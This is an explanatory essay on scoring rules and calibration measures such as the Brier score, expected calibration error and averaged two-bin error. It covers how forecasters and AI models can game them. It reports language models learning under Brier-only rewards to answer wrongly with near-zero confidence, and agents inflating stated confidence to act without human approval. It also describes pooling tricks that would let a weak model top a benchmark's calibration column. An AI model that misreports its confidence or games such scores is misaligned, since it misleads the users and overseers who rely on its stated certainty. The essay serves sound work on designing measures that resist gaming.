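# How to measure honest uncertainty when the party being measured can game the score

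## Honest uncertainty, calibration and scoring rules

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a claim that will turn out true or false, such as that it will rain tomorrow, that a government will fall before June, or that an answer to an exam question is right. Weather services issue these forecasts every day, and forecasting tournaments collect them on politics and sport. Researchers now also train and test language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) on the confidence the models state in their answers. A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, and the average over many forecasts serves as a grade.

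A forecaster who knows the scoring rule can try to improve the score instead of the forecast. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecasters often find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather, and so drift into "playing the system". In 1967 the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein defined this practice, hedging, as any difference between a forecaster's judgment and forecast, a definition Wilson and Ebert quote in their notes on forecast verification. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% but announces 20% to help the score has hedged.

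"Hedging" also has an everyday sense of avoiding commitment, which need not involve misreporting. A forecaster who says 60% because she believes 60% commits herself to nothing definite, but she reports her belief accurately. Two narrower terms avoid this confusion. Extremising means reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than one's belief, and moderating means reporting one closer to the middle, or closer to what rivals say. The "assessed party" is whoever's statements of uncertainty are being scored, which may be a person, an AI system or the company that built the system.

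### Honesty, calibration and informativeness

A report is honest if the stated probability equals the probability that the assessed party actually holds or acts on. The definition includes "acts on" because the word "belief" may apply only loosely to AI systems. If a program states 60% confidence in a software repair but installs it when doing so would only make sense at 95%, its stated probability differs from the one it acts on, whether or not it has beliefs.

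Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. Informativeness is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) makes a similar distinction between consistency, which is how well a forecast matches the forecaster's judgment, and quality, which is how well it matches what is observed. Only quality can be measured from the record. Since a designer cannot see what forecasters believe, and so cannot check their reports against it, the designer has to rely on a score that forecasters expect to maximize by reporting honestly.

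An example helps to keep the properties apart. Suppose that over 100 days the chance of rain is 0.9 on 50 days and 0.1 on the other 50. Rain should fall on about 45 of the wet-looking days and 5 of the dry-looking ones, so on 50 days in all. A forecaster who says 0.5 every single day is then perfectly calibrated. This is the base-rate forecast, the same probability for every question, equal to the overall frequency of the event. Nobody could plan a picnic by it. A colleague who can tell the two kinds of day apart, and says 0.9 on one kind and 0.1 on the other, is also perfectly calibrated and a good deal more useful. (The statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg used a similar pair of weathermen in the 1980s; *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) retells the story.)

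A constant forecast of 0.5 is honest if the forecaster cannot tell the days apart, but not if they can. The record is identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether the forecast was honest.

### How the Brier score divides

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier himself added the squares for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.)

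On a wet-looking day, the forecaster who says 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and by symmetry the expected score is the same on dry-looking days. The forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every day, whether or not it rains. The two therefore get different Brier scores even though they look the same on calibration.

To see why, collect all the days on which a forecaster gave the same report r, and let q be the frequency of rain on those days. The average score within the group is

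q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (r − q)² is miscalibration, the gap between what the forecaster said and what happened. The term q(1 − q) is the variance of the weather within the group, which is small when the forecaster has put similar days together. Averaging over all groups, and writing ȳ for the overall frequency of rain, one can split the variance term again, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step:

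Brier score = average of (r − q)² − average of (q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

Meteorologists call these pieces reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution measures informativeness, or how far the frequencies within the groups differ from the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, so no forecaster can change it. In the 100-day example it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and five possible forecasters would score as follows.

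| Forecaster | Report on wet-looking / dry-looking days | Miscalibration | Informativeness | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Honest and informed | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Informed, moderating | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Informed, extremising | 1 / 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Informed, reversed | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

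The last forecaster sabotages its forecasts, but they are still informative, because anybody who noticed the pattern could swap the labels and recover the best forecast in the table. The moderating and extremising forecasters are more relevant in practice. Both are miscalibrated but far more useful than the base-rate forecaster, which is perfectly calibrated. A measure of calibration alone, such as the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency), would wrongly rank the base-rate forecaster above them.

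In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. They have a stronger reason than the one the table provides. Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather, by following a mechanical procedure that uses no meteorology. Brier made a version of this point in 1950, when he noted that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not settle how useful the forecasts are, because one also has to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

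*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended this division from squared errors to other scores of the kind defined in the next paragraphs. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives a short general proof.

However, the total Brier score does not show its components separately. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) warns clinicians against reading a low score as a sign of good calibration. In his simulations, forecasts that overstated every risk by 0.1 had a median score of 0.064 in a population where most risks were far from one half, while perfect forecasts in a different population had a median of 0.168. Comparing the two scores would favor the miscalibrated forecaster, because most of the difference comes from the populations.

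### Why the honest report has the best expected score

Let p be the probability that the assessed party believes and r the probability it reports. By its own lights, it expects a Brier score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is the algebra of the previous section with a belief in place of a frequency. The term p(1 − p) does not contain r, so the report cannot change it. The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has a better (lower) expected score than any other. A score with this property is called strictly proper, while a proper score may allow ties. If the belief is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.22 for a report of 0.8, and 0.30 for a report of 1.

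Some sensible-looking scores fail the test. One is the unsquared distance between report and outcome. The expected distance is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which is a straight line in r and so is lowest at one end. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the forecaster should then always report 0 or 1, depending on which side of one half the belief lies. In the 100-day example, the honest forecaster expects a distance of 0.18, and one who reports the nearer extreme expects 0.10.

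This mistake still occurs. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests, as one way to keep language models calibrated, a training penalty equal to the distance between the model's probability for its chosen option and the correctness of that option. The penalty is meant to discourage inflated confidence, but it rewards the model for raising its confidence to 1 whenever the option is more likely right than wrong.

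The Brier proof shows that a misreport adds its square to the expected penalty, so small lies add very little. Shading a probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 in expectation, an increase that Hoessly describes as almost nonexistent. Strict properness guarantees that honesty gets the best expected score, but not by a large margin, so a modest outside reward can outweigh the difference.

### The log score and confident errors

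The other standard score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a certain and correct forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r has an expected log score of p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, so the log score is strictly proper too.

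The two scores part company over confident errors. Suppose the event does not happen:

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | minus infinity |

The Brier score penalises a wrong forecast made at 100% hardly more than one made at 99%. In the 100-day example, the extremising forecaster, who says 1 and 0, should expect to be wrong on ten days, yet does almost as well as the honest one by the Brier score. The log score has no lower limit, so a single one of those days would leave the extremising forecaster on minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, thinks this is sometimes right, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. The football prediction tournament in his department at York switched to log scores after 2014, and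 he reports that players still put all their probability on one outcome towards the end and finished on minus infinity.

The Brier and log scores also differ in how much they penalize dishonest reports near 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes 0.99 and reports 0.999 loses only 0.00008 in expected Brier score, but about 0.014 in expected log score. This favors the log score for questions about rare disasters, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand is crucial. However, under the log score, one confident error can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts, and the error may be the grader's. Designers often cap the loss by forbidding reports beyond, say, 0.01 and 0.99, but then a forecaster who believes 0.999 can't report it honestly.

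### Gaming and its three routes

Gaming a score means raising it without knowing better or reporting more candidly. It need not be intentional, and intent is often irrelevant in AI evaluation.

The familiar way to game a score is to misreport deliberately. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results told the organisers that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, and had looked for the submission most likely to win a prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) cite him in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* as evidence that misreporting happens in practice.

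A model can also learn to game a score by being trained on it. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards whatever earns more reward, so if misreporting earns more, the model learns to misreport, even if nobody planned it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small language model to answer questions and state its confidence, with the Brier score as the only reward. Its accuracy on easy mathematics problems fell to 0.03%, whereas the same model got 95% right when trained for correctness. A model that is sure to be wrong and reports a confidence near zero gets an excellent Brier score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that ordinary tests that count only right answers inadvertently reward a different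 behaviour, unwarranted guessing.

Selecting among candidates can inflate scores even when no one is gaming them and no system is trained on them. When a developer tries several versions of a system and publishes the one with the best score, or a tournament promotes its top finishers, some of what gets selected is luck. MacKay quantifies this with a forecaster who is always off by 0.1 on questions whose true probability is 0.5. Over 100 questions, this forecaster has about a 16% chance of a better Brier score than someone who knows the true probabilities. With ten such forecasters, each answering a separate set of questions, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is above 80%. If only that forecaster's record is published, readers will see an outstanding score.

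Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an AI agent that earns a calibration score and also gains from acting without human approval, where approval depends on the confidence it states. They argue that rational calculation, gradient-based training and selection all lead to inflated confidence. Their proof for training covers only certain families of models, but they also found inflation in three families of language model when they sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. If this is right, a designer learns little about whether a measure is safe by establishing that the assessed party is sincere.

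### The conditions behind the guarantee

Every measure that bases payments or rankings on a proper score relies on the proof of properness. The proof is correct, but it assumes five conditions, each of which fails somewhere in practice. Each later step in the design of a measure deals with one of these failures.

1. The assessed party cares only about its expected score. Suppose it also gains b for each unit of stated confidence, on the scale of the Brier score. It then does best by reporting p + b/2, so a bonus of 0.2 buys an exaggeration of 0.1. Thresholds are worse. If approval requires 0.9 and the belief is 0.8, clearing the bar costs 0.01, and any approval worth more than that makes the lie profitable. A prize for the top rank breaks the condition as well.

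2. The assessed party does not choose which questions or forecasts count. An honest, perfectly informed forecaster expects 0.25 on a toss-up and 0.09 on an event with probability 0.1. If half the questions are of each kind, the average is 0.17. By skipping the toss-ups the forecaster brings it down to 0.09, having learned nothing.

3. The assessed party does not choose the answer to which its confidence attaches. A weather forecaster cannot pick the event. A language model picks its own answer, and then says how likely that answer is to be right. An honest attempt with a 0.7 chance of success expects a Brier score of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence scores a perfect 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) raises this worry about its own training method, and answers it by adding a reward for correctness to the Brier score.

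4. The assessed party cannot influence the outcome. The proof treats p(1 − p) as out of reach. For a manager who forecasts whether her own project will be late, it is not: she can make the delay certain, forecast it with full confidence, and bring the whole expression to zero.

5. The grader marks correctly. A proper score elicits the probability that the grader will record a success, which is the probability of success only if the grader makes no mistakes. Tan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own work, since noise in the marking may seep into the confidence that a model learns to state. Suppose a grader rejects one right answer in ten and never accepts a wrong one. A model that is right 90% of the time then gets its best expected score by reporting 0.81, and if it honestly reports 0.9 it will look overconfident.

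## Choosing a calibration measure that misreporting cannot improve

A designer may want to measure calibration separately, even though the Brier score already contains it. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Take T forecasts and group the ones that share a value v. If n_v forecasts have that value, and a fraction ȳ_v of their events happened, then

ECE = Σ (n_v / T) × |v − ȳ_v|,

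where the sum runs over every value the forecaster used. Honest reports do not minimise this quantity, and two questions are enough to show it.

Suppose two independent events have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the forecaster knows this. If she reports 0.2 and 0.8, each report is alone in its group, so the observed frequency in each group can only be 0 or 1. Her error on the first event is 0.2 with probability 0.8 and 0.8 with probability 0.2, which averages 0.32. The second event gives the same average by symmetry, so her expected ECE is 0.32. If she instead reports 0.5 for both, which hides everything she knows about how they differ, the two reports form a single group. The error is zero if exactly one event happens, which has probability 0.68, and 0.5 otherwise. Her expected ECE is then 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16, half of what she gets by reporting honestly.

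Reporting 0 and 1 also scores better than honest reporting here, with an expected ECE of 0.20. When every forecast has a different value, ECE is the average absolute difference between report and outcome, which is the improper score that favours reports of 0 or 1.

Adding more questions does not stop misreporting from improving the ECE. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers true probabilities drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3. No two honest reports are the same, so the honest ECE stays above 1/3 however long the test is. With 10,000 questions, an honest forecaster gets about 0.48 on average, while one who always says 0.5 gets about 0.004. Even a forecaster who always says 0.51, which is slightly miscalibrated, gets about 0.01.

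They also prove more generally that replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average never increases ECE, its binned versions, or two smoother alternatives (the smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration), whatever the outcomes. For ECE, this is because pooling leaves only the gap between the average forecast and the overall frequency. That gap is the average of the original gaps, in which positive and negative values can cancel, so it cannot be larger than their average size. A developer can therefore use the trick without risking a worse score, and can compute the average from the forecasts alone before any outcome arrives.

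### Bins and rescaling

In practice most people compute ECE by dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. This helps honest forecasters, because each bin holds many forecasts and luck partly cancels, but not enough to stop misreporting from improving the score. With 1,000 questions whose true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, an honest forecaster should expect a binned ECE of about 0.03 with ten bins and 0.10 with a hundred. A forecaster who always says 0.5 should expect about 0.01 in both cases.

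Too few bins cause the opposite problem, because overstatements and understatements in the same bin cancel. The reversed forecaster of the previous section said 0.1 on wet-looking days and 0.9 on dry-looking ones. With a single bin, the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 0.5, so the measured error is zero.

The number of bins can change how models rank. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on different subsets of its training data and compared the resulting versions on a standard test with 100 categories. The relation between the usual calibration error and predictive quality reversed when they used 5 bins instead of 2,000. A developer who chooses the number of bins after seeing the results can therefore sometimes choose the ranking. The designer should fix the binning rule in advance and publish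 the raw forecasts so that others can try different bins.

Every classifier in that comparison had already gone through temperature scaling, a common way to adjust a model's confidence after training. The method divides the model's raw scores by one number, fitted on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. This makes all the model's confidences more or less extreme without changing its top-ranked answer. The adjustment is fine in itself, because if a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, users are better off with the corrected figure.

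Rescaling becomes gaming when the developer fits it on the test questions. Setting every forecast in a bin to the frequency observed there gives an ECE of zero. A flexible enough rescaling can also map all confidences to the same value, which is the averaging trick again. A designer can block both by requiring the developer to fit the rescaling on separate questions, freeze it before the test, and use a strictly increasing function, so that different confidences remain different. Users should also see the rescaled confidences, so that the test evaluates the product they get. A determined developer can still squeeze all confidences into a very narrow range, and the designer needs a different measure to prevent that.

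### The averaged two-bin calibration error

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. Hartline and colleagues found that a small change to the binned formula achieves this. Their averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) starts from a random threshold q between 0 and 1, which splits the forecasts into those below q and the rest. In each of these two bins, add up the differences between report r and outcome y and square the total. Then add the two squares, divide by T², and average over all thresholds:

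ATB splits the forecasts into two groups at a threshold q: those below q and the rest. In each group, it sums the differences r − y between forecast and outcome, then squares the sum. It adds the two squares, divides by T², where T is the number of forecasts, and averages the result over q.

The split changes only when q passes a forecast, so a program can sort the forecasts and compute the average exactly.

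To see why honesty minimises ATB, write r − y as (r − p) + (p − y), where p is the true probability. The first part is the misreport. The second part is luck, which averages zero and has variance p(1 − p). If the outcomes are independent their variances add, so the expected squared total in a bin is

(sum of r − p)² + sum of p(1 − p).

Each forecast belongs to exactly one of the two bins, so the luck terms across both bins add up to the sum of p(1 − p) over all the questions. Misreporting can move forecasts from one bin to the other, but it doesn't change this total. It changes only the misreport term, which is at its minimum of zero when reports are honest.

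The ordinary binned error can reward misreporting because it divides by the number of forecasts in each bin. Even if we square the gaps, each bin adds roughly p(1 − p)/T of chance error, regardless of its size. Ten bins therefore add about ten times as much as one, so a forecaster can expect a lower score by pooling forecasts into fewer bins. Dividing by bin size doesn't create this incentive if all bins have the same size, and Hartline and colleagues show that a squared error over equally filled bins is truthful too.

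In the two-question case, the luck terms add up to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Dividing by T² = 4 gives 0.08, and no report can bring the expected ATB below that.

| Reports when the truth is 0.2 / 0.8 | Expected ECE | Expected ATB | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 (honest) | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.084 | 0.20 |
| 0 / 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

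The reports 0.4 and 0.6 are off by 0.2 in opposite directions, so their errors cancel whenever they share a bin. One threshold in five falls between them and stops the errors from cancelling, which adds 0.004 to the score on average. The reports 0.5 and 0.5 always share a bin, so their errors always cancel and they score the same as honest reports.

A truthful measure prevents a forecaster from gaining by misreporting, but it need not reward her for knowing anything. Someone paid by ATB alone would have no reason to find out which event is likely. The designer should therefore pair ATB with a proper score. Adding the Brier score in any positive proportion works because honest reports minimise both, and only honest reports minimise the Brier score.

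ATB is a squared quantity, so a designer might use its square root in the combination to return to a familiar scale. Misreporting could then improve the score again, because in the two-question case the expected root is 0.23 for honest reports but only 0.16 for always reporting 0.5. The proof doesn't cover a pass mark either, since it concerns the average of ATB, not the probability of staying below a threshold.

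### When ATB is strictly truthful

Hartline and colleagues also call ATB strictly truthful. This is consistent with the tie in the table, which takes the two questions as given. Strict truthfulness applies earlier, when the forecaster commits to a rule for turning questions into probabilities before the questions are drawn at random.

Suppose each of two questions is equally likely to be the 0.2 kind or the 0.8 kind. The honest rule still has an expected ATB of 0.08. The rule "always say 0.5" has an expected ATB of 0.08 if there is one question of each kind, but 0.17 if both are the same kind, because its errors then point the same way and add up. Its average is 0.125. At this stage, only the honest rule achieves the lowest expected ATB.

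However, the honest rule's advantage shrinks quickly as the number of questions, T, grows. Hartline and colleagues prove that a calibrated forecaster's expected ATB, at this stage, equals the expected Brier score divided by T. With 1,000 questions, the expected ATB is 0.00016 for the honest rule and 0.00025 for the constant rule. The penalty for ignoring everything one knows is therefore only 0.00009, less than the 0.0001 penalty for always saying 0.51 instead of 0.5. ATB is strictly truthful, but that does not make it a replacement for the proper score.

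Both kinds of truthfulness depend on independent outcomes. Suppose a designer asks about the same coin toss twice. The honest reports are 0.5 and 0.5, and ATB is 0.25 however the coin lands. A forecaster who answers 0.25 the first time and 0.75 the second improves it to 0.203. Tournaments often contain questions that are nearly as closely linked, such as several about one election. A designer who wants the guarantee should keep only one question from each such cluster, or at least not attach rewards to ATB where clusters are large.

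### Forecasts made in sequence

So far the forecaster has submitted every forecast before learning any outcome. In weather forecasting and many tournaments, the forecaster learns some outcomes along the way and can use them to adjust later forecasts.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with three equal blocks of forecasts. Suppose each block lasts 100 days. In the first block, rain is a fair coin flip each day. In the second it is certain to stay dry, and in the third it is certain to rain, so an honest forecaster says 0.5, then 0, then 1. If it rains on 56 of the first 100 days, her only error is the gap of 0.06 in that block, which makes her ECE 0.02 over all 300 days.

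A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 throughout the first block, then checks the record. His forecasts of 0.5 covered 12 more wet days than dry ones, so he says 0.5 again on 12 days that he knows will be dry. He has now said 0.5 on 112 days, of which 56 were wet, and his ECE is exactly zero. If the first block had contained more dry days than wet ones, he would have said 0.5 on enough wet days from the third block to balance them.

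ATB does not protect against this, because the repair brings it to zero as well. The variance argument does not apply, because it requires reports that do not depend on the outcomes, and here the later reports depend on the earlier outcomes. The Brier score does penalize the misreporting. Each false 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.25, which raises the average over the 300 days from 0.083 to 0.093.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to define truthfulness for calibration measures, and it tested existing measures against that definition. Among measures that distinguish good constant forecasts from bad ones in the long run and give the good ones an average error that approaches zero, it found large gaps between the honest forecaster's error and the lowest attainable error. The three blocks are an extreme case, but such gaps can arise without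 certainty about later events. For any series of independent events with probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, the honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows like the square root of the number of forecasts, while some strategic forecaster's grows far more slowly.

Their remedy, the subsampled smooth calibration error, hides which forecasts count. It keeps each forecast with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error on those that remain, and averages over all possible selections. The smooth calibration error weights the differences between outcome and report by a function that may change only gradually with the report, and uses whichever such function gives the largest error. A repair that balances the full record usually leaves a random half of it unbalanced. In the 300-day example, averaging over the possible weather, the honest forecaster expects a total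 error of about 2.8 and the one who makes repairs expects about 2.1. Without subsampling, the forecaster who makes repairs would have an error of zero.

Misreporting can still improve a forecaster's score, but by less. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the honest forecaster's expected error is never more than a fixed multiple of the lowest attainable error. This is reassuring in theory, but less so for an organiser whose prize depends on small differences, because the gap this bound allows may be larger than the differences between contestants.

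Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, sought a measure that also limits the regret of people who act on the forecasts, meaning how much worse they do than if they had relied on the best constant forecast. They proved that if such a measure gives honest forecasts of fair coins a suitably small error, it must greatly reward misreporting in some situations. This conflict largely disappears if the events' probabilities contain a little random noise, and for that case they constructed a measure that is truthful up to a modest factor.

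### Why exact truthfulness is out of reach

In August 2026 Gokul and colleagues settled the broader question of whether any sequential calibration measure can be exactly truthful. They also require the measure to be complete and sound. Completeness means that the expected error of calibrated forecasts shrinks to zero as forecasts accumulate, and soundness means that the expected error of miscalibrated forecasts stays above some positive level. Without these conditions the problem is trivial, since a measure that always returns zero is truthful. The Brier score is also truthful for sequences, but it is not complete, because an honest forecaster of fair coin flips always scores 0.25.

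They prove that no sequential measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful, even when all the events are independent. To see why, suppose a forecaster faces 50 fair coin flips, followed by 50 events that are certain to happen, and by very bad luck all 50 coins come up 0. If she is honest, her record shows fifty forecasts of 0.5 for events that never happened, and looks badly calibrated. If she keeps saying 0.5 through the certain events, her record shows one hundred forecasts of 0.5 with exactly fifty successes, and looks perfectly calibrated. A measure that favours records that look calibrated will therefore give her a better score for misreporting.

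This reasoning assumes that the measure ignores the order of the forecasts. The full proof removes the assumption, as follows.

1. Compare two kinds of record, both based on fair coin flips. In a calibrated record every report is 0.5. In a miscalibrated record the report is 0.5 whenever the outcome is 0, and 1 whenever the outcome is 1, so that 0.5 always precedes a failure. If the measure is complete and sound, then in long enough records it gives the calibrated kind a lower expected error.

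2. Turn the calibrated kind into the miscalibrated kind one position at a time. Since the expected error is higher at the end than at the start, it must rise at some step. Call that position m.

3. At position m the two versions differ only when the outcome is 1, where one has the report 0.5 and the other has the report 1. So there is some history of earlier reports and outcomes after which, if the next outcome is 1, reporting 0.5 gives a lower expected error than reporting 1.

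4. Build a forecasting problem in which that history can arise under honest reporting. The earlier events are fair coins wherever the history has 0.5, and certain successes wherever it has 1. Event m is certain to happen, and the later events are fair coins. If the history does arise, the forecaster knows that event m will happen and does better by saying 0.5.

The history in step 4 occurs only if every earlier coin comes up 0, which is very unlikely, so the gain that the proof guarantees is tiny. For 100 forecasts, it is about 3 × 10⁻³² times the difference between the expected errors of the two kinds of record. The theorem therefore rules out perfect truthfulness, but it does not rule out measures that are truthful for all practical purposes.

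Gokul and colleagues then build such a measure. They take the smooth calibration error, now averaged over the T forecasts, subtract a tolerance that shrinks as T grows, and set the result to zero if it is negative. They then add the average Brier score, multiplied by a small weight that also shrinks. An honest forecaster's calibration error almost never exceeds the tolerance, so her total error is essentially just the Brier part, and no strategy can bring the expected Brier part below the honest level. For long enough series, the ratio of her expected total error to the lowest attainable is exponentially close to 1.

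The drawback is that the tolerance can be large. One setting the theorem allows is T^(−1/4), where T is the number of forecasts, which gives a tolerance of 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts and 0.32 for 100. If a forecaster's smooth error is below the tolerance, only the Brier score penalizes miscalibration. At the scale of most tournaments, the construction is therefore a Brier score with an extra penalty for gross miscalibration, and its near-perfect guarantee holds only for long enough series.

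A designer can often avoid the problem by collecting all forecasts before revealing any outcomes. ATB is then exactly truthful, provided the questions are independent. When forecasters must learn some outcomes before they finish forecasting, it is sensible to base rewards on a proper score, such as the Brier score, and publish calibration only as a description.

### Calibration errors on AI benchmarks

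Most AI benchmarks collect all the answers before they reveal any results, so the worry is pooling rather than sequential repairs. The best-known benchmark with a published calibration error is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 expert-level questions in its final version. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports how often each model is right and how well its stated confidence matches. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and another model marks the answer. The calibration error is a root-mean-square version of binned ECE, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap across bins.

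The table shows some of the entries from late November 2026, in per cent. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies the named models. The last column gives each model's share of wrong answers, which is the error it would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Published calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the board | 54.8 | 39 | 45.2 |
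| Second-highest accuracy | 46.5 | 20 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 55.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 63.8 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 95.6 |
| Lowest accuracy on the board | 2.7 | 89 | 97.3 |

The last column shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did hardly better than a model that always claims certainty. Much of the gap between the leader's error of 39 and the errors in the 80s at the bottom would exist even if these models were always certain, because a model that is right more often has less room for overconfidence. The model with an error of 20 is the exception, since it is much better calibrated than rivals of similar accuracy.

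The choice of questions also raises the errors. The organisers kept only questions that several leading models got wrong (or, for multiple choice, answered no better than chance). A model whose confidence is about right on ordinary questions will tend to look overconfident on these.

Suppose Nova Pro had given the same answers but stated a confidence of 4% every time. Its accuracy was 4.4%, so with all the answers in one bin its calibration error would be 0.4. If the software split the answers into groups of 100, chance differences between the groups would raise the error to about 2. The best calibration error on the board is 20, so one of the weakest models would become the best calibrated. Its developer would need to know only its approximate accuracy, which is already public.

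Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy, so reporting 4% confidence on every answer would not move Nova Pro up the board, but it would mislead anyone who chose a model by the calibration column. Adding a Brier column would not fix this, because the Brier score also favours a model that is reliably wrong and reports low confidence. Nova Pro would score about 0.04, where lower is better, while the most accurate model would score 0.25 if it also reported its own accuracy every time.

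## What one forecaster's record can prove

Truthful measures remove the reward for misreporting, but an organiser may also want to know whether a forecaster knows anything at all. The obvious approach is a pass-or-fail test of the track record. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the best-known test, which the statistician A. P. Dawid described in 1982. A forecaster passes if the forecasts are well calibrated over a long record. Dawid showed that anyone who reports the true probabilities will pass.

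A forecaster who always predicts the base rate also passes the calibration test, but he has to know the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who can randomise doesn't need even that knowledge to get as close to perfect calibration as he likes on every possible sequence of outcomes. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected the paper on the grounds that the result could not be true, and that it took seven years to appear.

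The randomising is essential. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, a forecaster who follows a fixed rule is off by at least 50 percentage points every day. The proof lets the weather depend on everything that has happened so far and on the forecaster's method, but not on a random number he hasn't drawn yet.

### How an ignorant forecaster stays calibrated

An easier test compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how to pass it. The forecaster says 0.5 on the first day. After that he says 1 whenever his past forecasts have been too low on average, and 0 whenever they have been too high. If the first day is wet, his forecasts total 0.5 less than the number of wet days, so he says 1 for the second. If it rains again, the gap stays the same, but if it is dry, his total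 rises to 0.5 above the number of wet days and he switches to 0. The gap never exceeds 0.5, so after 100 days his average forecast is within 0.005 of the frequency of rain.

Dawid's test checks each forecast value separately, which takes a little more work. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a short procedure. Divide the scale into, say, ten bins, and use only their midpoints (0.05, 0.15 and so on) as forecasts. Then, each day:

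1. For every midpoint, check whether the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast lies inside its bin.
2. If it does for some midpoint, or if some midpoint is still unused, forecast that midpoint.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring midpoints such that it rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the upper one. There must be such a pair, because it cannot have rained too rarely after the lowest midpoint or too often after the highest.
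4. Pick one of the two at random, with chances inversely proportional to their accumulated errors.

For example, suppose the forecaster has said 0.45 on ten days, of which seven were wet, and 0.55 on ten days, of which four were wet. At a rate of 0.5, the boundary between the bins, each group would have five wet days, so he has two too many at 0.45 and one too few at 0.55. He therefore says 0.45 with probability 1/3 and 0.55 with probability 2/3. If it rains, the larger error grows by half a day if he said 0.45, and the smaller error shrinks by half a day if he said 0.55. Weighted by their probabilities and the sizes of the errors, these changes balance, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. If it stays dry, both changes reverse and still balance.

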